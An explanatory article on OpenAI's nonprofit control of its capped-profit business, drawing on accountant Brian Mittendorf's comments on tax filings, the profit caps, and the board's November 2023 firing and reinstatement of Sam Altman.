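# Brian Mittendorf and OpenAI's nonprofit control of a capped-profit company

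## Who is Brian Mittendorf, and what has he said about OpenAI?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit board still controlled it in November 2023, when it was worth tens of billions of dollars. On 17 November that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and most of the staff rebelled, and five days later Altman had the job back.

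Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, is one of the academics whom American reporters consult about the law and accounting of charities. Those rules matter for OpenAI because its directors ran a charity that controlled a business, and they did not answer to shareholders as the directors of an ordinary company do. His only known commentary on OpenAI is an emailed statement from March 2026 about tax forms and the company's product, which does not discuss Altman's firing.

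### Nonprofits and their duties

A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders. It can charge for its work and end the year with a surplus, but everything it has must serve its stated purpose. Here the word means a US charity that pays no income tax on its charitable work. Its charitable purpose is the public aim set out in its legal documents. Beaty (2024) reports for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, that OpenAI's founding papers in Delaware gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. To get its tax exemption, OpenAI also had to explain that purpose to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and did so in September 2016.

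A fiduciary duty is a director's legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the organisation. For directors of a business, this usually means serving the shareholders, while for directors of a charity it means serving its purpose. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Beaty that when the nonprofit and for-profit sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. In practice, though, boards tend to have a lot of room to decide what that purpose requires. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who sits on the American Bar Association's nonprofit committee, said in the same report that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision, and often defer to its judgement as long as no director stands to gain financially.

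The Form 990 is the public yearly return that tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS. Filers report their mission, board size, income, spending, grants and top salaries. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives its mission in one sentence and lists nine voting board members. Charities have no share price or shareholders' meeting, so the form is often the best evidence available to outsiders.

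### An accountant who writes about charities

Mittendorf holds the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting at Ohio State's Fisher College of Business and a courtesy professorship at the university's John Glenn College of Public Affairs. According to his Fisher College faculty profile, *Brian Mittendorf*, he specialises in nonprofit accounting, managerial accounting (the figures managers use inside an organisation) and the role of accounting in supply chains. He is a certified public accountant. He earned his doctorate at Ohio State in 2002, taught at the Yale School of Management, and returned to Ohio State in 2009. He has published more than 60 peer-reviewed articles and teaches students to read the financial statements of nonprofits and governments.

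Most of Mittendorf's research is about companies rather than charities. His curriculum vitae, published by Fisher College of Business, lists many papers on how firms price goods that pass between their own divisions, when a company should buy from a rival, and what it gains or loses by publishing information. Anil Arya co-wrote most of them. A smaller share of the research is about charities. Mittendorf and Arya wrote about performance measures in nonprofits in 2015 and donors' reliance on accounting figures in 2016. In 2022, they and Ram Ramanan published a study of company insiders who donate shares and how those gifts affect stock markets. That year, the three also sent the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a comment on its proposed insider-trading rule.

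He writes for general readers in The Conversation, a website where academics explain the news, and in the charity press. One of his articles for The Conversation was titled "What Do the Clinton Charities Actually Do and Where Does Their Money Go?" ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, dates it to 14 September 2016, in the last weeks of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The title fairly describes his approach, which is to find out what an organisation does and then trace its money. He took the same approach in an article on telemarketing. According to its summary on The Conversation, for-profit fundraisers often keep more of the money they collect for nonprofits than they should.

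Philanthropy Daily's *Brian Mittendorf*, a list of his pieces for that site, includes "What goes wrong when charities get obsessed with growth". It argues that organisations dedicated to doing good get into trouble when they put money first. The summary mentions no AI company, so the article should not count as a statement about one, although anyone who came across it after November 2023 could take it for a verdict on OpenAI because its cautionary tale comes from Silicon Valley.

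Mittendorf's most persistent subject is the donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants to other charities later. In 2018 he called on the sponsors to release their data so that people could judge whether the funds were changing how donors behave. Later articles in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Brian Mittendorf* deal with the non-cash assets given to the funds and with the politically active charities that receive gifts from them. He often argues that the published figures leave out much of what people want to know, and his comment on OpenAI continues this line of thought.

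### The comment on OpenAI

On 24 March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the original nonprofit has been called since October 2025, promised to give away $1 billion over the following year. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, covered the pledge for the Associated Press and described the nonprofit's earlier activity. The nonprofit's tax filings suggested that it had cut back sharply, with expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business.

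In an email to Beaty, Mittendorf warned against relying too heavily on those filings. Beaty paraphrased him as saying that the forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or showing how far those activities served the charitable mission. Mittendorf wrote that people "tend to focus on the financial part of that", which he put as a question: "Is the immense value creation being used to further a charitable objective?" He considered it just as important "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned."

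OpenAI has become enormously valuable, and the financial question is whether the nonprofit's share of it pays for anything charitable. The nonprofit's Form 990 helps answer this, and the first one since OpenAI's restructuring reached the press about eight months after Mittendorf's email. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the filing, puts the foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants for that year at about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents in grants for every thousand dollars of assets. It would be unfair to make much of this ratio yet, because the foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million and a charity cannot give away shares in a private company as easily as cash.

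The email's question about the product is harder. For many charities, spending is a rough guide to the work, as when a soup kitchen's food budget mostly turns into meals. OpenAI's stated mission is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, should benefit all of humanity. Whether that happens depends largely on what the business builds and sells. The amount the foundation gives away would not show whether the product did good or harm. Beaty does not print Mittendorf's reasons for doubting the forms, but one is probably that no line on a Form 990 measures whether a chatbot is good for people.

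Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, read OpenAI's 2024 tax return and reports in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. The change does not prove that OpenAI acts differently, but it gives outsiders something to ask the board about.

Ebrahim also wrote the explainer on the OpenAI crisis that The Conversation published on 30 November 2023. Mittendorf did not write it, so its arguments are not evidence of his views, but it would be easy to credit it to him because The Conversation lists him among its writers on charities.

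No known statement by Mittendorf addresses the firing, the board's duties during those five days, or the cap OpenAI placed on its investors' returns at the time. He may well have made one, since he speaks to many outlets, including NPR and the Wall Street Journal. The 2026 email is not a substitute for such a statement. In the words Beaty quotes from him, Mittendorf asks whether OpenAI is serving humanity but does not answer. Beaty, not Mittendorf, adds that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had raised the same question when he sued the company for allegedly betraying its mission.

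### *Beyond Profits* and the firm with two aims

Of Mittendorf's research, the work closest to OpenAI's situation is *Beyond Profits* (Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan, January 2019), an economic theory paper that is not about OpenAI. It studies "hybrid entities", firms that value both the profits they generate and the benefit they provide to customers. The paper examines how such firms affect the information that companies in an industry choose to disclose, when a hybrid can survive, and what mix of hybrid and ordinary firms an industry will settle into.

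It may seem odd that a firm could care about something besides profit and hold its own against a rival that does not. A textbook example, which is not the article's own model and leaves disclosure out, makes it less so. Two firms sell the same product. Production costs nothing, and the price equals 12 minus the total number of units on the market. Each firm chooses its output as the best reply to the other's. The ordinary firm maximises its profit. The hybrid maximises

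profit + *w* × consumer surplus

where consumer surplus is the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, and *w* is the weight that the hybrid gives to it.

| Weight *w* | Hybrid's output | Rival's output | Price | Hybrid's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 3/5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

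If the hybrid puts zero weight on its customers' interests, the two firms are identical. At a weight of one third, the hybrid produces more, the rival cuts back because less of the market is left to supply, and the hybrid earns a higher profit than it would by pursuing profit alone. At three fifths, that advantage is gone. Above three fifths, the hybrid earns less than it would by pursuing profit alone, and at a weight of one it gives its product away. The result depends on the rival believing that the hybrid will stay committed to its customers, since otherwise the rival would have no reason to cut back.

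Arya and colleagues similarly conclude that firms with aims beyond profit can be an "endogenous characteristic" of many industries, meaning that such firms can arise and last through ordinary competition. They also find that a firm's incentives to disclose information change if it is a hybrid or competes against one. A firm that cares only about profit considers how its rivals might use what it publishes, while a hybrid that also values its customers considers how the information would benefit them. The hybrid's competitors, in turn, have to allow for a rival that will respond to news differently from an ordinary firm.

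This gives some reason to doubt that competition must destroy the mission of a company such as OpenAI. It also suggests that a mission-driven company and its competitors may be more or less open than ordinary firms. Beyond that, the theory has limited relevance to OpenAI. The hybrid in *Beyond Profits* aims to benefit its customers, while OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity, including people who never use its products and might be harmed by them. The theory is also about competition between firms, so it doesn't settle what a charity's directors owe to its purpose when investors want something else.

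The textbook example also differs from OpenAI in that it treats *w* as a fixed number that everyone knows. At OpenAI, the weight on the mission depended on who sat on the nonprofit's board, and most of those people left the board in November 2023.

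## How did OpenAI's nonprofit control a company with outside investors?

OpenAI's nonprofit board could put the mission ahead of profit because the charity kept control when OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019. Before that, OpenAI had relied on donations. The charity's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show about $97 million in contributions from 2016 to 2018. The charity spent $51.5 million in 2018 and ended that year with net assets of about $2.2 million.

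This was far too little for what its leaders planned. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced in *OpenAI LP* that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. As a charity, it could pay high salaries (its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million in 2016), but it could not sell shares to investors or offer researchers shares that might become hugely valuable, as start-ups do. An ordinary company could do both, but its directors would usually have had to serve the shareholders. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote in the announcement that no legal structure they knew of struck the right balance. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit partnership underneath the charity, moved most of its staff there, and called it a "capped-profit" company.

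### From the charity down to the operating company

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in the profits but don't manage it. OpenAI made the charity the general partner and made investors and staff limited partners. Its tax return for 2022 still lists the partnership, but the 2023 return lists limited liability companies instead, with the same division between running the business and profiting from it. By then the structure had four main layers.

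The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the structure and had no owners. Its directors governed it and chose their own successors. According to OpenAI's return for 2023, the directors are the charity's members, and the members elect the directors. The business paid the directors who worked for OpenAI. In 2022, Altman received $62,400 and Sutskever $312,849, according to OpenAI's return for that year. Two of the six outside directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, received $75,000 each from the business, and the other four received nothing.

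The nonprofit managed the business through OpenAI GP LLC (GP stands for general partner), which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes as wholly owned and controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI GP had no outside investors, and the 2022 return lists its income and assets as zero. It governed the companies below it, so whoever controlled the nonprofit's board also controlled those companies.

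The next layer down was a holding company, OpenAI Holdings LLC, which pooled the stakes of staff, investors and the nonprofit itself. Staff held "profits interests", which are worth nothing when the company grants them and pay out only if it later gains value. Four of the 11 directors, officers and employees named on the 2022 return took part in this arrangement.

The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global LLC, the operating company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the operating company, which OpenAI GP also governed. Microsoft, the other investors and the staff could each take profits up to an agreed ceiling, and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest.

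### Money without votes

Shareholders in an ordinary company have a claim on its profits and elect its directors, but OpenAI's investors had only a contractual claim on profits. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a total investment of $13 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). In return, Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and could place 20 of its own people among OpenAI's engineers, about one in ten. But it had no vote for the nonprofit's board. Nadella testified that nobody told him in advance that the board planned to fire Altman (The Next Web, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*).

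Investors agreed that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A large purple box at the start of their paperwork warned them of this. In the later operating agreement, OpenAI went further and advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on another of OpenAI's warnings, that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" once AGI exists. Such language made it harder for an investor to complain later that the board had sacrificed profit, but it did not oblige anyone to keep investing.

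Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Reid Hoffman was on the first board while his charitable foundation was among the first investors, and the announcement does not explain whether a foundation's stake counted as the director's own.

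OpenAI had also committed to having a majority of independent directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, listed this commitment as a safeguard. At the end of 2022, six of the nine directors were independent and the other three worked for OpenAI. Three of the independent directors left between February and May 2023, so for almost six months before the firing, only half of the board was independent.

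The last safeguard limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft first invested, Fortune (2019) reported that the company would be OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising anything short of AGI. Brockman said that OpenAI could refuse to license even this earlier technology if licensing it went against the mission. The board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, declaring it would have ended Microsoft's access. On paper, the board's few unpaid outsiders could therefore help cut off OpenAI's largest investor from what might be its most valuable technology. At the 2026 trial, however, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. His claim is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, and it needs support from the contract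 because he was arguing that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

### The profit cap in numbers

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The table compares that stake under the original cap and under a cap of seven times the investment, which is closer to what later investors accepted.

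| Investor's share without a cap | Investor gets (100 times) | Nonprofit gets (100 times) | Investor gets (7 times) | Nonprofit gets (7 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $70 million | $930 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $70 million | $2.93 billion |

In the first row, the investor makes five times its money, a return that would please most investors, and neither cap applies. An investor below its cap wants higher profits just as much as an ordinary shareholder does, so the cap did little to make investors more patient or careful. Its main effect was to determine who would get the profits if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that few companies ever have.

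OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* records that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Microsoft's terms came out at the trial, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times. Under the terms Luciano-Adams reports, the $92 billion worked as a ceiling, since the nonprofit was to receive what remained after all the investors had reached their targets, though The Next Web calls the figure a projection.

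In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the ceiling would also rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the forum post appeared. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Musk's lawyers showed to the jury, contains the same yearly increase. Four such increases would have raised a $92 billion ceiling to about $191 billion. Each would have delayed when the nonprofit began to collect profits above the ceiling, and if profits were slow to arrive, it might have waited a very long time.

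David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated from the 2023 terms that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion before everyone reached their targets, close to the $272 billion that Zvi cites from the columnist Matt Levine. That total included a capped stake of $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times more. His question is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out the nonprofit's right to everything above $275 billion, which could have been worth a fortune or almost nothing, depending on how large OpenAI became.

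### What the public accounts left out

Outsiders could see very little of this arrangement. OpenAI had until 15 November 2023 to file the nonprofit's Form 990 for 2022, and by then investors were valuing the business at about $86 billion. On that form, the nonprofit reported $44,485 in revenue for the year, almost all of it investment income, with $1,611 in donations.

The figure is so small because a Form 990 covers one legal entity, and OpenAI's sales, computing bills and losses belonged to the companies below the charity. OpenAI set it up this way to protect the charity's tax exemption. In its 2023 return, OpenAI explains that the structure kept the subsidiaries' activities from counting as the nonprofit's own, and that the companies allocated the nonprofit no income or loss that year. Even dealings between the nonprofit and its subsidiaries are hard to follow. The 2022 return lists $3.75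 million in leases from the nonprofit to the partnership, none of which appears in total revenue, probably because the form counts rent only after subtracting costs.

In the written part of the return, OpenAI lists ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and the speech-recognition system Whisper among the charity's accomplishments for 2022, on the ground that the charity controlled the company that made them. The return therefore includes the products but none of the money behind them. This fits Mittendorf's later warning that the forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI did.

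Consolidated accounts, which treat a parent and the companies it controls as a single business, would have shown OpenAI's total sales and losses and probably something about what it owed to investors. OpenAI reported in the 2023 return that independent auditors had included the charity in consolidated accounts, but federal tax rules do not require charities to make such accounts public.

The governing documents were another possible source, since they set out who could appoint or remove directors and how the voting limits worked. OpenAI stated in its 2022 return that these documents were available on request, but it refused when WIRED asked for them, as the magazine reported in January 2024. The 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, has a new policy: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." A charity may keep its bylaws private, but OpenAI was asking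 the public to trust its structure without letting them see the documents that defined it.

Some things did change between the returns for 2023 and 2024.

| Nonprofit's Form 990 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.36 million | $0.69 million |
| Donations received | $5.02 million | $4,433 |
| Grants paid | $2.64 million | $7.61 million |
| Total assets at year end | $22.7 million | $14.7 million |
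| Directors at year end | 3, all independent | 9, of whom 8 independent |
| Independent directors' pay from OpenAI's companies | $0 | about $971,000 |
| Included in consolidated audited accounts | Yes | No |

The charity gave away nearly three times as much in 2024, mostly by drawing on its savings, but the change in directors' pay matters more for control. According to ProPublica's figures, the companies that the eight independent directors supervised on the charity's behalf paid each of them between about $53,000 and $144,000 in 2024. The directors still counted as independent because the form's rules disregard reasonable fees for serving on a board. These amounts are ordinary for a large company and don't suggest that the pay corrupted anyone's judgement. But the outside directors of 2023 were unpaid, so they had one less reason to care how the business did.

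OpenAI also rewrote its mission statement in the 2024 return. It dropped the word "safely", as Ebrahim noticed, and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, nearly three weeks after the capped structure ended, so the new wording probably reflects what OpenAI had become by then. The supplementary notes, which cover 2024, still explain the caps.

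### The end of the caps

OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed. In May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped-profit model had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies, and that everyone would now hold ordinary stock. On 28 October, OpenAI's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the change was complete and valued the nonprofit's new shareholding at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025).

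The nonprofit had exchanged its claim to all profits above the caps for 26% of the company. By a rough calculation from Schizer's figures, the 2023 terms would have given it $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion in profits and everything beyond that. A 26% share gives it more if total profits stay below about $363 billion, and less if they go higher. If the yearly increases had doubled every cap, the break-even point would have been about $727 billion. The calculation ignores investors who arrived after 2023 and does not discount future profits.

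Critics of the exchange look mainly at the highest outcomes. In a passage Zvi quotes, Lovely uses an economist's assumptions about the value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. Taylor argues from timing, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The old arrangement had been slow to pay, with the nonprofit's share of the capped-profit companies' income at zero in both 2023 and 2024.

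## What did the firing and return of Sam Altman show about mission and investors?

In November 2023, almost two years before the capped structure ended, the nonprofit's board used its greatest power over the business by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, the directors had reversed the decision, and most of them were leaving the board.

### The five days

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said this had not been feasible until several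 directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Those departures, in early 2023, also cost the board its independent majority.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

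On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from his job. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The announcement also described most of the board as independent, which was true only because Altman and Brockman had just left it.

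OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembers the other directors as much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

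Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was in charge for two days, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI subsidiary to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter to the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text, in which they threatened to join the subsidiary unless every director resigned and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

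GZERO Media reported that Thrive Capital and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Nadella said he would welcome it, even though he had offered to hire OpenAI's staff at Microsoft. Microsoft stood to benefit whether or not Altman returned. In the Anchorage Daily News' *The idea of OpenAI is dead* (2023), the venture capitalist Adam Struck said Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI's value for nothing and no longer had to answer to a charity.

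The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman and Brockman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) names the new directors as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and OpenAI promised an independent review. The staff did not get everything they had demanded, because D'Angelo stayed and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

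### What came out about the board's reasons

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary the following March but not the report. WilmerHale found that the November statement had described the board's reasons accurately and that the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

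The summary warrants some caution because the board that issued it was formed in the deal that restored Altman. Still, it is not especially favorable to him, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Toner had given much the same explanation before the review began. Fortune (2023) quotes her telling the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust."

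Musk lost his lawsuit, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but several of the people involved testified under oath at the 2026 trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the nonprofit board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

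Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

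If these accounts are right, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain, because directors cannot judge whether a product is safe enough to release if the chief executive misreports its safety reviews. But the accounts are not equally well supported. Sutskever's account of a similar dispute, over the GPT-4 Turbo model, came from Murati. Under questioning, he admitted that he had not known whether the model went through the safety board. He also said he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo because "it didn't occur to me".

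### Whom the directors owed

OpenAI's directors governed a charity, so a fall in the value of Microsoft's stake was not in itself a breach of their duty. It could matter indirectly, because OpenAI needed money and computers to pursue its purpose, and directors who carelessly ruin what a charity owns may be failing the charity. A CNN analysis, published by ABC 17 News as *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, instead assumed that the board's first obligation was to its shareholders, and called Microsoft the most important of them.

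Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, three scholars of nonprofit law, defend the directors on this basis in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). They write that the board seemed worried that it was increasingly unable to supervise Altman and to tell whether he was advancing the charitable purpose. If so, the directors who removed him were doing their duty. This reading of the board's concerns was a guess at the time, but Toner's and McCauley's testimony has since supported it. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, agreed that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He added that a board should not tolerate a false claim about a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe.

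In a 2023 explainer, which Digital Planet at Tufts also published, Ebrahim divided the question into three duties: obedience to the mission, care in making decisions, and loyalty, which means avoiding or dealing with conflicts of interest. He thought the board had tried to fulfill its duty of obedience when it fired Altman. On care, he asked whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT with enough safeguards, and thought the board could reasonably question this. On loyalty, he objected that half the directors drew salaries from the business they were supposed to oversee, and he was not surprised that all three sided with Altman.

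His point about salaries is a fair criticism of the structure, but Sutskever does not fit it well. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $5 billion in November 2025. It was presumably worth much less in 2023, but he still had a great deal to lose when he voted for the firing. He later denied worrying about his shares that weekend.

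The board was weakest on care, and the evidence for this was not available to Ebrahim when he wrote. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors speak to particular colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. A more careful board would have tested second-hand claims before acting on them and planned for the days after the announcement. The board's failure to do so probably falls short of a breach, because the law gives charity directors a lot of discretion and none of the three independent directors held shares in OpenAI. The defence by Aprill and colleagues is therefore convincing about what the directors were entitled to do, but less convincing about how they did it.

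### Why the board could not make it stick

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, thought the board had defeated its own aim. In her view, ChatGPT's success had made OpenAI dependent on Altman to bring in revenue and investment, and the directors underestimated how popular he was. She told the Anchorage Daily News on the Monday that they were left with a "principled ethos of safety, but no one left to implement it." She was speaking before Altman's return, when the loss of the staff looked likely. She thought the board had fired him over safety, which the directors later denied. But her criticism doesn't depend on the motive, because a board that wants AI developed in a particular way needs people to develop it.

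Sutskever's evidence supports her on the misjudgement, since he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". The board also gave employees little reason to side with it. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup", while the official explanation remained a single sentence about candour.

A fuller explanation might not have been enough, though. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots and knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, yet within days she was working to bring Altman back. Sutskever wrote the memo and then signed the letter. Both say they acted to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

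*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives an explanation that depends less on the directors' mistakes. The chapter describes OpenAI's staff and Microsoft as "superstakeholders", meaning people or firms that a company cannot do without and that also hold a large share of its future profits. OpenAI had guarded its mission against shareholders, who had little power over it anyway, but had given a stake in the profits to those who could halt its work. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

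The staff had money at stake that week because they were waiting to sell shares to Thrive Capital, one of the investors pressing the board. After the firing, outside investors were backing away from such sales and considering valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion. Aprill and colleagues write that the staff letter might have meant more if its signatories had not been hoping to profit.

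This explains the staff's power better than their motives, and the chapter's account of what happened is, by its own admission, speculative. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a different reason. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others may have been loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated them. Even without greed, the letter could have been near-unanimous, because an employee who believes that most colleagues will leave has little reason to stay, whatever they think of Altman. Microsoft's offer made leaving easier by giving everyone the same place to go.

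The board had real legal control. It removed the chief executive against the wishes of OpenAI's largest investor, and no court or shareholder vote overturned the decision. It also appointed two interim chiefs in three days. But it could not make employees work for them, and the Harvard chapter is persuasive that purer governing documents would not have changed that. Kreps is also right, since a better prepared board might have kept more of the staff, though it would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

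### Could bringing Altman back have served the mission?

The directors' reversal looks like a surrender to people with money at stake, and it may have been, but it could also have been the right decision for a board that cared only about the mission. Such a board would value OpenAI's survival only if it served the mission. Toner's reply to the executives was therefore less outlandish than it sounded to the staff, who quoted it in their letter as evidence against the board. A charity may sometimes serve its purpose best by closing. Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but his answer that week was "definitely" no.

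If OpenAI had closed and its staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same people would have built much the same systems without a nonprofit board above them. The move might have caused some delay, and Deb Raji, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, guessed that Microsoft would need at least six months to get the new group running. But the charity would have lost its influence over the technology and probably most of the value of its claim on future profits. A director who believed the staff would leave could reasonably conclude that an OpenAI under Altman, with new directors and an outside review, was the better of two bad options for humanity.

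It was harder to tell whether the threat was credible, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and leaving could have made the shares that many of them hoped to sell worthless. Murati still thinks the danger was real. She said at a Bloomberg event that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Her own support for Altman helped create that danger, as Toner suggested when she testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the one who set it.

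Giving in also weakened the board in a way that would not have been visible that week. Once staff have forced a board to take back a chief executive, he is much harder to dismiss again, even for a better documented reason. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones and that OpenAI disbanded both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. The reinstatement did not necessarily cause these changes, but they weaken the argument that bringing Altman back protected the mission, because that argument depended on OpenAI remaining more careful than Microsoft.

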